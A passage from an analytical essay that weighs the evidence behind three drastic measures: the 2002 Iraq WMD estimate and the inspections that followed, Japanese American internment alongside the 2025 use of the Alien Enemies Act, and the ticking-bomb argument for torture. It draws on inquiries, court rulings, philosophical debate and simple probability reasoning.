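| Gaps in knowledge | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| Nuclear programme | Named agencies dissent, with reasons | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding it |
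| Drones | The Air Force thinks their main role is probably reconnaissance | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological agents |
| Attack on the United States | Low confidence; likely if Saddam feared for his regime | No such judgement, but a new phrase about biological agents reaching "the US Homeland" |

Some cuts made the public paper less alarming. It left out, for example, the claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Tenet explained in his *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the paper omitted the judgements about when Saddam would use his weapons because the agencies did not want to show him how they expected him to act. That is a fair reason to keep those judgements secret, but it doesn't explain why the paper dropped "we judge" and the dissents, which mattered greatly to anyone deciding how to vote.

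Members of Congress could read the full 92-page estimate. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites a Washington Post report that no more than six senators read beyond the five-page summary, though 22 later claimed to have read it all. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read it and voted against the war. Jackson doubts that reading it would have changed many other votes, since even the estimate's dissenters thought Iraq wanted nuclear weapons.

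### The test that was under way

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003. *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (Arms Control Today, 2003) lists 731 inspections at 411 sites by UNMOVIC and 237 at 148 sites by the IAEA. The inspectors gave no notice, and Iraq nearly always let them in promptly.

The inspectors found some banned items. They supervised the destruction of 72 of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. They also found a few empty chemical warheads, a small amount of a mustard gas ingredient, and 231 undeclared missile engines. They found no stockpiles and no mobile weapons plants. The vehicles and containers they saw included mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment.

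The nuclear inspectors came close to a complete answer. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had found no evidence or "plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His staff had used Iraqi design papers, purchase records and committee minutes to reconstruct the history of the rocket project and show why the tolerances kept changing. They also found that industrial capacity at most sites had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years, which made it harder for Iraq to restart a weapons programme.

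Chemical and biological weapons were harder to settle. Blix reported that the long list of open questions was no shorter at the end than at the beginning. Inspectors had asked 54 scientists for private interviews, and only 14 had given one. On 7 March, in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) estimated that resolving the key remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even with active Iraqi cooperation. In January, ElBaradei had already asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003).

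The inspections did not stop the war, partly because the two sides wanted them to show different things. Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, so finding nothing did not clear it. Supporters of the war could take an empty building as a sign of good concealment. According to the UN's account of the 7 March meeting, some Council members also argued that Iraq had disarmed only because it faced an imminent attack. They had a point, since Blix thought outside pressure probably explained the inspectors' easy access, and the United States could not keep an invasion force in the Gulf indefinitely. Even so, Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, remarked that American patience seemed to run out at about the time the Iraqis became more active.

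By the intelligence agencies' own estimates, a few months' delay carried little risk, so the case for invading in March 2003 was weak, whatever the merits of preventive war in general. The agencies expected no Iraqi bomb before 2007 unless Iraq obtained weapons-grade material abroad. They thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a stronger case for war. They judged an attack on American soil most likely if he believed his regime was about to fall, and an invasion would give him reason to believe that.

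### Would careful analysts have suspected weapons anyway?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would probably have changed the agencies' confidence more than their conclusion that Iraq had hidden weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden a biological programme until 1995. It had also obstructed inspectors for years, even though it could apparently have ended crippling sanctions by telling the truth. Analysts could think of no better explanation for this behaviour than hidden weapons, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had them.

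The real explanation was odd, and few people would have guessed it. Saddam had got rid of the stockpiles but did not want his enemies, above all Iran, to be sure of that, and the Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of these decisions. The WMD Commission accepted much of this reasoning. It expected the agencies only to have been "less wrong" and franker about what they did not know.

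Jervis's argument works well for the October 2002 judgments on chemical and biological weapons. No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had these weapons. The Senate committee later agreed that analysts could reasonably have inferred this, but not that they could reasonably have stated it as a certainty.

It works less well for the nuclear programme, which did most to make the threat seem catastrophic. State Department analysts looked at the same evidence and declined to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. British analysts accepted that Iraq could modify the tubes for use in centrifuges, but noted that they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. So a more careful reading of the evidence was possible at the time.

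The argument also weakens with time. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst in October put the chance that Iraq had chemical or biological stockpiles at 80%, and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. By March, after nearly four months in which inspectors found none, the analyst's estimate should have fallen to about 67%. With a 75% chance of finding real stockpiles, it should have fallen to 50%. Analysts who had more trust in American intelligence about where the weapons were should have lowered their estimates by more when sites turned out to be empty. Blix said that intelligence tips had led inspectors to nuclear papers in one private house, but in other cases to sites with nothing forbidden.

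Jervis also doubted that a more cautious estimate would have prevented the war. He may well have been right, because the administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But a cautious estimate would have given Congress and allied governments much better grounds for insisting that the inspectors finish.

### Analysts or policymakers?

Four large inquiries reported on the failure, and each had limits on what it could examine. Most of the findings of Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group appear in the account of the WMD Commission, often called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen. Wald (2006), a member of the commission, writes in *Analysts & Policymakers* that its mandate was to assess whether the agencies had the authority, training and resources to warn of threats. Media Matters (2006) quotes the commission's statement that "we were not authorized to investigate how policymakers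 used" the assessments. The opening pages of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) list what the senators postponed. Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry had the widest remit.

| Inquiry | Main findings | What lay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, July 2004 | Most key judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support | Whether officials' public claims matched the intelligence, left to a second phase; the White House also withheld the president's daily briefs |
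| Iraq Survey Group, autumn 2004 | No significant stockpiles; the nuclear effort ended in 1991, though Saddam remained interested in reviving it after sanctions | Why the agencies had been wrong |
| Robb-Silberman, March 2005 | Poor collection, poor analysis and a failure to admit how much was assumption; no evidence of political pressure on analysts | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Chilcot, July 2016 | Britain joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options; the government presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Whether the war was legal |

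The first official American inquiries therefore blamed the analysts at least partly because analysts were the people they could investigate. Arms Control Today's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* made this criticism when the Robb-Silberman commission reported.

There is still a good case that the analysts' errors were mostly their own. The belief in hidden weapons predated the Bush administration, and the tubes dispute began in spring 2001, before the attacks of 11 September. The WMD Commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had told the president what they believed, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that pressure had changed their judgements. The commission also argued that policymakers should press analysts, sometimes to the point of discomfort, to explain what they do not know.

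Critics reply that the pressure all went one way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists signs of it, including Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw reports and a separate Pentagon intelligence unit. It also cites the speed of the NIE and the number of dissents, but these are weaker evidence, since Congress wanted the estimate quickly and a dissent shows that an agency did not give way. Analysts' denials do not settle the matter, because, as former senior intelligence officer Paul Pillar pointed out, few analysts would admit that politics had shaped their work, and successful pressure is usually subtle.

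Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, found that the CIA had drafted its public paper by July 2002, before Congress requested the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. Every change between the draft and the final text strengthened the charges. This is good evidence that the paper was meant to persuade. It is weaker evidence that pressure created the underlying belief, because the July draft shows that the CIA already held most of it.

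Before the estimate existed, Cheney had already declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so it can hardly have persuaded him. The Senate committee's second phase, published in June 2008, found that much of what officials said about weapons matched the intelligence, but their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not. Republicans on the committee objected to parts of that report. On the whole, the analysts were chiefly responsible for the mistaken belief, and the policymakers for leaving out the doubts about it in public and for refusing to wait. Chilcot reached a similar view of the British government. He found that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that containment could have continued for some time, and that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to go on.

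### What the war cost

At the end of 2002, Mitchell Daniels, the White House budget director, told The New York Times that a war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By December 2014, Congress had approved about $815 billion for Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neta Crawford of Brown University's Costs of War project estimated the cost of war in Iraq and Syria at about $1.79 trillion by March 2023, or $2.89 trillion with veterans' care to 2050. Her totals include the later campaign against Islamic State, so not all of the cost follows directly from the 2003 decision to invade.

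Nearly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011. Chilcot said in 2016 that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009, and that more than a million people had been displaced. Crawford estimated that fighting had killed between 550,000 and 580,000 people in Iraq and Syria by 2023, and that indirect causes such as disease may have killed several times as many.

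The invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, whose forces had killed or injured more than 20,000 people with chemical weapons in the 1980s, by the CIA's count. But the insurgency that followed included al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became Islamic State, and in 2014 the United States went back to war in Iraq to fight it.

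## Does the evidence concern the people who will bear the measure? Japanese American internment

The estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong, but it did concern the country that was invaded. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast because of a danger from Japan, which had just attacked Pearl Harbor and was winning battle after battle in Asia. The danger was real, but the officials who ordered the removal had almost no evidence connecting it with the people they removed.

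A case for acting against a group makes two claims, that an enemy means harm and that these particular people would help it. Evidence for the first claim is often plentiful and frightening, and people easily mistake it for evidence of the second. One way to separate them is to set aside everything that concerns the enemy and look at what is left. It also helps to substitute a different group for the accused one and see whether the same facts would seem as damning.

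### From Pearl Harbor to Executive Order 9066

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. President Roosevelt at once invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows the government to detain nationals of a hostile country. Within days the FBI had arrested 1,291 Japanese, 857 Germans and 147 Italians, most of them from lists it had already drawn up. Some people were listed on thin grounds, such as teaching Japanese or being a Buddhist priest. The government was already holding nearly everyone it had planned to arrest before any senior official proposed removing a whole population.

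On 15 December the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, returned from a short visit to Hawaii and wrongly told reporters that a "fifth column", meaning people secretly helping the enemy from inside the country, had done very effective work there. The official report he released the next day did not mention a fifth column, and the FBI's agent in Honolulu testified that there had been no sabotage during the raid. But West Coast newspapers ran the story under headlines about treachery, and no top government official publicly corrected it.

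In January local politicians, American Legion posts and farmers' associations began demanding the removal of Japanese Americans. The Grower-Shipper Vegetable Association, whose members competed with Japanese American farmers, later admitted in the Saturday Evening Post that its reasons were selfish. But in a government survey, most Californians thought the authorities had the situation in hand, and between 23% and 43% wanted further action.

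The Justice Department drafted a press release on 1 February stating that the military situation did not require the removal of American citizens. General John DeWitt, the Army commander on the West Coast, objected to that line after meeting with California's governor. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, believed that the country could not trust even citizens of Japanese descent, but he wrote in his diary on 10 February that acting on that belief would make "a tremendous hole in our constitutional system". The next day he telephoned Roosevelt, who told him to go ahead. DeWitt sent his written justification on 14 February, three days after Roosevelt's answer.

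Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February. It allowed military commanders to exclude anyone from areas they chose, and did not mention Japanese Americans, although everyone involved knew it was aimed at them. The Army first encouraged people to move inland on their own. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians' *Summary* calls this policy "bizarre" from a military standpoint, because a saboteur could find plenty of dams and power lines in Idaho. The governors of the inland states made the same point and refused to take the evacuees unless they were under guard. Their refusal is largely why the government went from moving people to imprisoning them.

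### What officials already knew

A month before Pearl Harbor, Curtis Munson, a businessman gathering intelligence for the White House, reported that most Japanese on the West Coast were loyal or at worst hoped to be left alone. He estimated that the intelligence services had 250 to 300 suspects in each naval district, and that the services privately thought only 50 or 60 of them were really dangerous.

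Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of Naval Intelligence had better credentials. He had worked in Japan, helped break a Japanese spy ring in southern California and ran a network of informants among the *Nisei*, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants. In late January 1942 he estimated that about 3% of people of Japanese descent, or 3,500 in the whole country, might act as saboteurs or agents, and he thought the government could identify them individually. Even if all 3,500 had been saboteurs, removing everyone meant uprooting more than 30 other people for each saboteur.

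J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told the Attorney General on 3 February that the demand for mass removal was based mainly on "public and political pressure rather than on factual data". Ringle, Munson and Hoover also agreed that Japan had mostly used white Americans and Europeans as spies, partly because it did not trust the Nisei.

Some of the intelligence was less reassuring. Munson expected a little sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, and thought local people were well placed to report ship movements. The FBI's agent in Honolulu predicted that 95% of the Japanese nationals in Hawaii would welcome an invasion. Hoover doubted that the Nisei would stay loyal if Japan invaded, and the FBI's offices in San Diego and Seattle strongly favoured removal. A careful official could have supported close surveillance, guards at aircraft factories and more arrests. But according to the Commission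 on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, none of the intelligence services recommended mass exclusion.

DeWitt seems not to have consulted them. Ringle travelled to San Francisco twice to see DeWitt's aide, Colonel Karl Bendetsen, but failed both times. The table compares DeWitt's more concrete arguments, most of them from his 1943 *Final Report*, with what other officials found.

| DeWitt's argument | What other officials found |
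|---|---|
| Spies on shore were in radio contact with Japanese submarines | The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored broadcasts, had no open case of an enemy alien with a transmitter. The Army and Navy had been reporting each other's signals as Japanese |
| FBI raids had turned up guns and explosives | The haul included a truckload from a sporting goods shop. The Justice Department found no sign that anyone meant to use any of it for Japan |
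| Many Japanese Americans lived near sensitive sites | "Sensitive" included power lines, dams and oilfields, so most people in farming country lived near one |
| They needed protection from vigilantes | Attackers had committed five murders and 25 other serious crimes by mid-February, but the War Department's John McCloy told DeWitt in 1943 that this was a job for the police |

The remaining points concerned language schools, religion, ethnic associations and children sent to Japan for part of their education. The political scientist Morton Grodzins later applied the same tests to Italians on the West Coast. They too had language schools, active consuls and relatives abroad, as well as newspapers that supported Mussolini, and their fishermen lived in more strategic places. DeWitt told Congress in 1943 that nobody need worry about Italians "except in certain cases", whereas a Japanese person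 remained Japanese whatever their citizenship. His case therefore depended on race, and he had written in his recommendation that the "Japanese race is an enemy race".

DeWitt also had a personal reason to exaggerate. The Army had just dismissed General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, for being unprepared, and DeWitt said that he was "not going to be a second General Short". He could lose his career by doing too little, but he probably had nothing to lose by overreacting, because Japanese Americans had few votes and few defenders.

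### Sabotage, or the lack of it

Earl Warren, then California's Attorney General, made a more careful version of DeWitt's claim that the absence of sabotage confirmed the danger. That February, he told a House committee that this absence was the most ominous sign. He thought saboteurs were timing their attack, as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor.

Quiet is evidence of a plot only if it is more likely with a plot than without one. Suppose an official in December 1941 thought there was a 20% chance of an organised network, that a network would have had a 50% chance of showing itself within ten weeks, and that a loyal community would have had a 5% chance of producing some incident. After ten quiet weeks, the estimate should have fallen to about 12%. If the network was so disciplined that it would certainly have waited, the estimate should have risen only to about 21%, so even on the assumptions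 that suit Warren best, the quiet was almost no evidence of a plot.

If an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it, if only slightly. DeWitt's reasoning broke this rule. Ten weeks passed without sabotage, which is what one would expect if the suspects were loyal.

The attack on Pearl Harbor had also tested Warren's theory that sabotage would come with an attack, since Hawaii had far more people of Japanese descent than California. Munson saw this at once and wrote that "an attack is the proof of the pudding". Japanese Americans in Hawaii had helped to defend the islands. Defenders of internment point to one exception, on the small island of Niihau, where a Japanese pilot crash-landed after the raid and a Nisei resident helped him to threaten the other islanders. The incident shows that such help was possible, as Ringle's 3% estimate allowed, but it is weak evidence about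 120,000 people on the West Coast.

### Hawaii

Hawaii was more than 2,000 miles closer to Japan than the West Coast was. Nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than 35% of the population, and the commission's chapter *Hawaii* reports that the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody during the war. People of Japanese descent never made up more than 3% of California's population, yet the Army removed all of them from the West Coast. If the danger had come from ancestry, there would have been more reason for mass removal in Hawaii than on the West Coast.

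The contrast doesn't show that officials in Hawaii were wiser or kinder. Knox wanted to move all the Japanese off Oahu, the main island, and other leaders in Washington pressed for large removals. Why this did not happen is debated. According to *America's Two Japanese-American Policies*, the historian Roger Daniels stressed the islands' need for workers, the difficulty of shipping so many people and the personal role of General Delos Emmons, the military governor. On that account, mass removal did not happen largely because of practical obstacles, when officials should have rejected it on the evidence.

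Hawaii was also under martial law for nearly three years, with curfews, censorship and military courts in place of civilian ones. Those controls might partly explain the lack of sabotage there, so Hawaii's experience does not prove that California would have been safe without any precautions. But it is good evidence that the Army could protect a much more exposed place without removing a whole ethnic group. Martial law also harmed people, and in 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that Hawaii's military courts had lacked the authority to try civilians.

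### The Supreme Court and the missing evidence

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, deliberately broke the Army's curfew for people of Japanese descent and refused to report for removal. In June 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his curfew conviction without ruling on removal. The justices accepted that the military could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal. The Justice Department had given them hardly any facts about sabotage or espionage in its brief. It asked them to take notice of general conditions, and argued that Japanese Americans might be disloyal because the United States had treated them so badly.

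Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, had stayed home when the Army ordered him to leave. The court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in December 1944. Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must give the most rigid scrutiny to restrictions on a single racial group, and then accepted the Army's judgement with very little scrutiny. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, looked at the claim that there had been no time for individual hearings. The Army had issued its first exclusion order nearly four months after Pearl Harbor and its last after nearly eight. In about six months, British tribunals had examined some 74,000 German and Austrian nationals and interned only 2,000. (Britain abandoned that restraint when France fell in 1940 and interned many thousands more, most of whom it later released.)

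In his dissent, Justice Robert Jackson doubted that judges could ever assess a general's claim of necessity, because they see only the evidence the general chooses to offer. He concluded that they should not enforce such orders at all, since a ruling in the Army's favour would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for the next official who claimed an urgent need.

On the same day, the court ruled for Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee whose loyalty the government conceded. The justices held that Congress had never authorised detaining loyal citizens, and did not say whether it could have. The War Department had announced the end of the mass exclusion one day earlier.

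Jackson was right about the evidence. In April 1943 Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer working on the Hirabayashi case, came across Ringle's findings and warned the Solicitor General, Charles Fahy, that leaving them out "might approximate the suppression of evidence", but Fahy left them out. In 1944 department lawyers drafted a footnote for the Korematsu brief to tell the court that DeWitt's claims about radio signalling conflicted with information the department had. The War Department protested, and the version that reached the justices was too vague to reveal the conflict.

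The War Department had also hidden the first version of DeWitt's report. In it, DeWitt wrote that individual hearings were skipped because no hearing could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, not for lack of time. This contradicted the government's argument in court, which relied on urgency. Officials revised the passage and tried to destroy the original copies. One survived, and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found it in the National Archives in the early 1980s, at about the time the legal historian Peter Irons found the memos by Ennis and his colleagues.

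### Redress, and what remains of *Korematsu*

Lawyers used these documents to reopen the old convictions. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, threw out Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, finding that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts. Hirabayashi won on appeal in 1987, largely because of the altered report. Neither court could overrule the Supreme Court, so the wartime precedents stood.

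The commission had published its findings earlier in 1983. It blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership, and estimated uncompensated losses of income and property at between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 dollars. In 1988 Congress passed and President Reagan signed a law that gave each survivor an apology and $20,000. About 82,000 people received the money, more than 40 years after the camps had closed. Warren, who later became Chief Justice, regretted his part. Higgins quotes Justice William Douglas, who had voted against Korematsu, as saying that the case "was ever on my conscience".

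The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in June 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, where it upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but that it had nothing to do with the case before the court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority was repeating the logic of *Korematsu* by accepting a national security claim without seriously examining the reasons for it.

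Each had a point. Refusing entry to foreigners is very different from imprisoning citizens, and presidents have long had wide powers over it. But the majority relied partly on an agency review whose report the administration would not disclose, so the justices were again judging a claim without seeing the evidence for it. They also did not overturn the Hirabayashi ruling.

### The intercepted cables

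The best defence of internment rests on secret intelligence that DeWitt never mentioned. Before the war, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in an operation called MAGIC. In January 1941 Tokyo told its diplomats in the United States to recruit agents, and mentioned Japanese residents and the Nisei among possible sources. That May the Los Angeles consulate reported contacts with reliable Japanese near the ports and aircraft factories, and with Nisei in the US Army. David Lowman, a former National Security Agency official, argued in the 1980s that these messages explain the decision. Roosevelt and Stimson had access to them but could not cite them in public without revealing that the United States had broken the code. The writer Michelle Malkin revived the argument in 2004.

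This would explain why the public case was so poor. The commission had not discussed the cables in its main report, but replied in an addendum that they did not justify exclusion. In the same instructions, Tokyo also told diplomats to recruit communists, Black Americans, labour union members and antisemites, and nobody proposed removing those groups from the coast. The cables record what consuls hoped for and claimed, and much of the information they sent home came from newspapers and other open sources.

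There is also little sign that the cables drove the decision. When Stimson discussed it in his diary, he wrote about race, the Constitution and an old book predicting a Japanese invasion, but not the cables. Secrecy might partly explain that omission, but it cannot explain why the government did not remove the Japanese American population of Hawaii, where the intercepted traffic pointed to far more spying, directed from the Honolulu consulate. Even at face value, the cables were a reason to watch the consuls' contacts, which the FBI and Naval Intelligence were doing. They contained no information about the children, the elderly and the tens of thousands of other people whom the Army sent to the camps.

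### The Alien Enemies Act again

On 14 March 2025 President Trump invoked the act that Roosevelt had used in 1941. It applies in a declared war or when a foreign nation or government carries out an "invasion or predatory incursion". Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. He declared that the authorities could immediately remove any Venezuelan member aged 14 or over who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The next day the government flew more than 100 people to a prison in El Salvador under the act.

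This was much narrower than the 1942 order, since it covered alleged gang members and no citizens. But the government had trouble showing two necessary links, one between Venezuela's government and the gang's activities in the United States, and one between the gang and each prisoner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, concluded in April 2025 that Venezuela's government was probably not directing those activities. To identify members, officials used a points system that counted tattoos, among other things. CBS News reported that many of the men had no criminal record, although people without a record could still be members.

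The Supreme Court has ruled on the second link but not the first. In April 2025 it held that detainees must receive notice and a real chance to challenge their removal, and twelve days later it stopped the government from removing a group held in Texas. In September a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found the proclamation unlawful because the gang's conduct was not an invasion or predatory incursion. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, then dismissed it in August 2026 without deciding the question, because the government had meanwhile used ordinary immigration law to deport all three men who sued (Elrod, 2026, *W.M.M. v. Trump*).

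Judge James Ho, writing separately in that case, would have gone further in the president's favour. He wrote that courts must defer when a president declares an invasion. In California, Judge John Holcomb also thought the president's power under the act close to unlimited, but he blocked removals because the government would not explain what process it would offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Arevalo Millan v. Trump*. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeal in November 2026, according to *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an article from the partisan website The Gateway Pundit that quotes the motion.

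No binding ruling therefore settles whether a president can declare an invasion of this kind, and the proclamation remains available. In *The End of the Alien Enemies*, the law professor Steve Vladeck still considers the litigation a practical defeat for the government because, by every public indication, it has removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025. He credits the Supreme Court's insistence on notice and hearings. The government deported some of the same people through ordinary procedures, which suggests to him that it may never have needed the extraordinary power. Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reports that the Supreme Court has agreed to review a separate proclamation, which uses a claimed invasion to block asylum at the border. That case may soon test how far courts defer to such declarations.

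## Is this the only measure that would work? The ticking bomb and coercive interrogation

In 1942 the Army had almost no evidence about the people it removed. The CIA had a stronger case after the September 11 attacks, because some of its prisoners were senior members of al-Qaeda, the group responsible. But the agency also claimed that coercion produced information it could not have got otherwise. People who propose drastic measures usually claim that nothing milder will work, and the *ticking bomb* scenario is the purest form of that claim.

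### The argument and its conditions

Terrorists have hidden a bomb in a city, and it will go off within hours. The police have caught the man who planted it, and he refuses to say where it is. They cannot evacuate the city, and nobody else knows the location. If they torture him, he will tell them, and thousands of people will live.

The argument is hard to dismiss, because the prisoner created the danger and could end his own suffering by talking, and anyone who accepts killing an attacker in self-defence has to explain why hurting this man is worse. The next step, as Scheppele describes it in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, is that anyone who would torture in this case cannot believe torture is always wrong, and only has to decide when to use it.

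The story settles in advance six things that a real official would have to find out:

1. The bomb exists and will go off.
2. This captive knows where it is.
3. Time is too short for slower methods.
4. Force will get the truth out of him.
5. Nothing else would.
6. The practice will stay confined to cases like this one.

*What Sense Can It Make to Say That Something Is Absolutely Wrong?*, a UCLA Law Review essay also titled *Heaven*, has a very similar list and treats the last item as the most important.

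If an official is 80% sure of each of the six conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 95% each it is about 74%, and at 60% it is below 5%.

The conditions are probably not independent, though. A good informant inside the terrorist cell would make it more likely both that the bomb exists and that the police have the right man. Other conditions are less likely to hold together. A captive who knows that the bomb will go off at noon only has to hold out, or keep sending the police to wrong addresses, until then. With more time, force might have a better chance of working, but so would an ordinary search. The chance that every condition holds would be 80% if the doubts overlapped completely, so that either everything held or nothing did, and zero if they overlapped as little as possible. The careful method is to ask how likely each condition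 is *given that the earlier ones hold*, and to multiply those figures.

The ticking bomb story persuades people because it assumes certainty. Someone who weighs only expected harm might still accept torture for a one-in-four chance of saving a city, but an official who accepts less than certainty has no obvious place to stop. In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the philosopher David Luban asked what the police should do with a man who may know something, or with a large group of captives of whom only one knows. Kleinig argues in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* that the ticking bomb argument, read strictly, sets conditions that no actual case would meet and, read loosely, also justifies torture in many other cases.

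Mayerfeld, who defends the absolute ban on torture, holds that real ticking-bomb cases do not occur. Supporters of the ticking-bomb argument often cite Abdul Hakim Murad, who was part of a plot to blow up airliners over the Pacific and was tortured by Philippine police in 1995. In The Forward's *Experts Debate 'Ticking-bomb' Torture*, a critic points out that most of the useful intelligence came from Murad's computer. Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz, who has often used the case, conceded in the same article that it was not exactly a ticking bomb.

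### One act, or a rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses separately whether a single act of torture could ever be right and whether the law should ever permit torture. Someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

Dershowitz wrote in *Warming Up to Torture* (2006) that he personally opposes torture, but that democracies have used it in extreme situations and will go on doing so whatever anyone says. His *Tortured Reasoning* traces his proposal for "torture warrants" to a visit to Israel, where officials were defending the regular use of physical pressure by citing the ticking bomb. He asked his audience why they did not limit it to ticking bombs and require a judge's approval in advance. He hoped that warrants would make torture rarer and make somebody answerable for it.

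There is reason to doubt that they would, though the question is partly empirical. A judge would hear only from officials who said a bomb was about to go off, and would have minutes to decide. Justice Jackson's worry in *Korematsu*, that judges see only the evidence a general chooses to offer, applies even more strongly here. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry, in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, objects to Dershowitz's picture of citizens too squeamish to act without a warrant. Someone who was certain of saving a city would act anyway and accept the punishment, so the warrant would mainly help people who were less sure.

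In an influential 1978 article, the philosopher Henry Shue allowed that torture could be permissible in an imaginary case that met every condition, though he wanted it to remain illegal. He withdrew that concession in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006). According to Philosophy Now's *Torture and Ticking Bombs*, Shue found two faults in the example. It includes helpful features that rarely occur in reality, such as the right captive and a prompt, true answer, and it leaves out awkward ones, mostly the organisation that torture requires. Interrogators would need training and practice, so a government that wanted to be ready for the one justified case would have to keep a staff of torturers.

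Luban's objection is also to the institution of torture. He argues that liberals came to see cruelty as a special evil because it stood for the tyrannical state they feared most. In *what's wrong with torture?*, Levine paraphrases him as saying that killing someone can do more harm than torturing them, but that the torturer represents tyranny more perfectly. The ticking bomb scenario makes torture look respectable to liberals by presenting the torturer as a reluctant rescuer.

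Absolutists hold that torture is wrong whatever the consequences. International law also bans it absolutely. The ban dates from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and the UN General Assembly repeated it unanimously in 1975. Some absolutists object to the act itself, in which a person with complete power over a defenceless victim uses pain to turn the victim's own will against them. Others argue that only a rule without exceptions will hold when officials are frightened.

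Critics answer that hardly anyone is an absolutist about killing, which seems worse than many forms of torture. One reply is that a soldier or police officer may kill someone who is still a threat, whereas a prisoner no longer is one. That reply is weak in the ticking-bomb case, because the prisoner's silence prolongs the threat. A better reply is that a guilty prisoner can end his ordeal by talking but an innocent one has nothing to say, and the interrogator cannot tell them apart because both insist that they know nothing. The argument about rules holds even if torture would be right in the imagined case, which makes it stronger than Mayerfeld's claim that the case never happens, since a single real example would refute him. But absolutists of either kind have to accept that they would let the bomb go off if the story ever came true.

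### The necessity defence

Criminal law already has a doctrine for emergencies, the *necessity defence*. A court may excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The court hears the facts afterwards and decides only that person's case.

In 1987 an Israeli commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, relied on the necessity defence to let the security service use "moderate" physical pressure in interrogations. By the late 1990s B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, estimated that interrogators were using it on about 85% of the Palestinians they questioned. In September 1999 the Supreme Court banned the practice. Chief Justice Aharon Barak wrote that an interrogator charged with a crime might still plead necessity, and that a court might accept the plea in a true ticking-bomb case. But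 he held that a defence for individuals after the event could not authorise a government agency to plan such acts in advance, and that only parliament could grant that power, openly. Human rights groups say the exception has since become a loophole, because the authorities have hardly ever prosecuted an interrogator.

The US Justice Department took nearly the opposite course. On 1 August 2002 its Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government binding legal advice, sent the White House a memo saying that "necessity or self-defense may justify" methods that might violate the law against torture. The same day, it approved specific coercive methods for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, relying on the CIA's statement that its interrogators were certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. The department withdrew the White House memo in 2004, after newspapers had published it.

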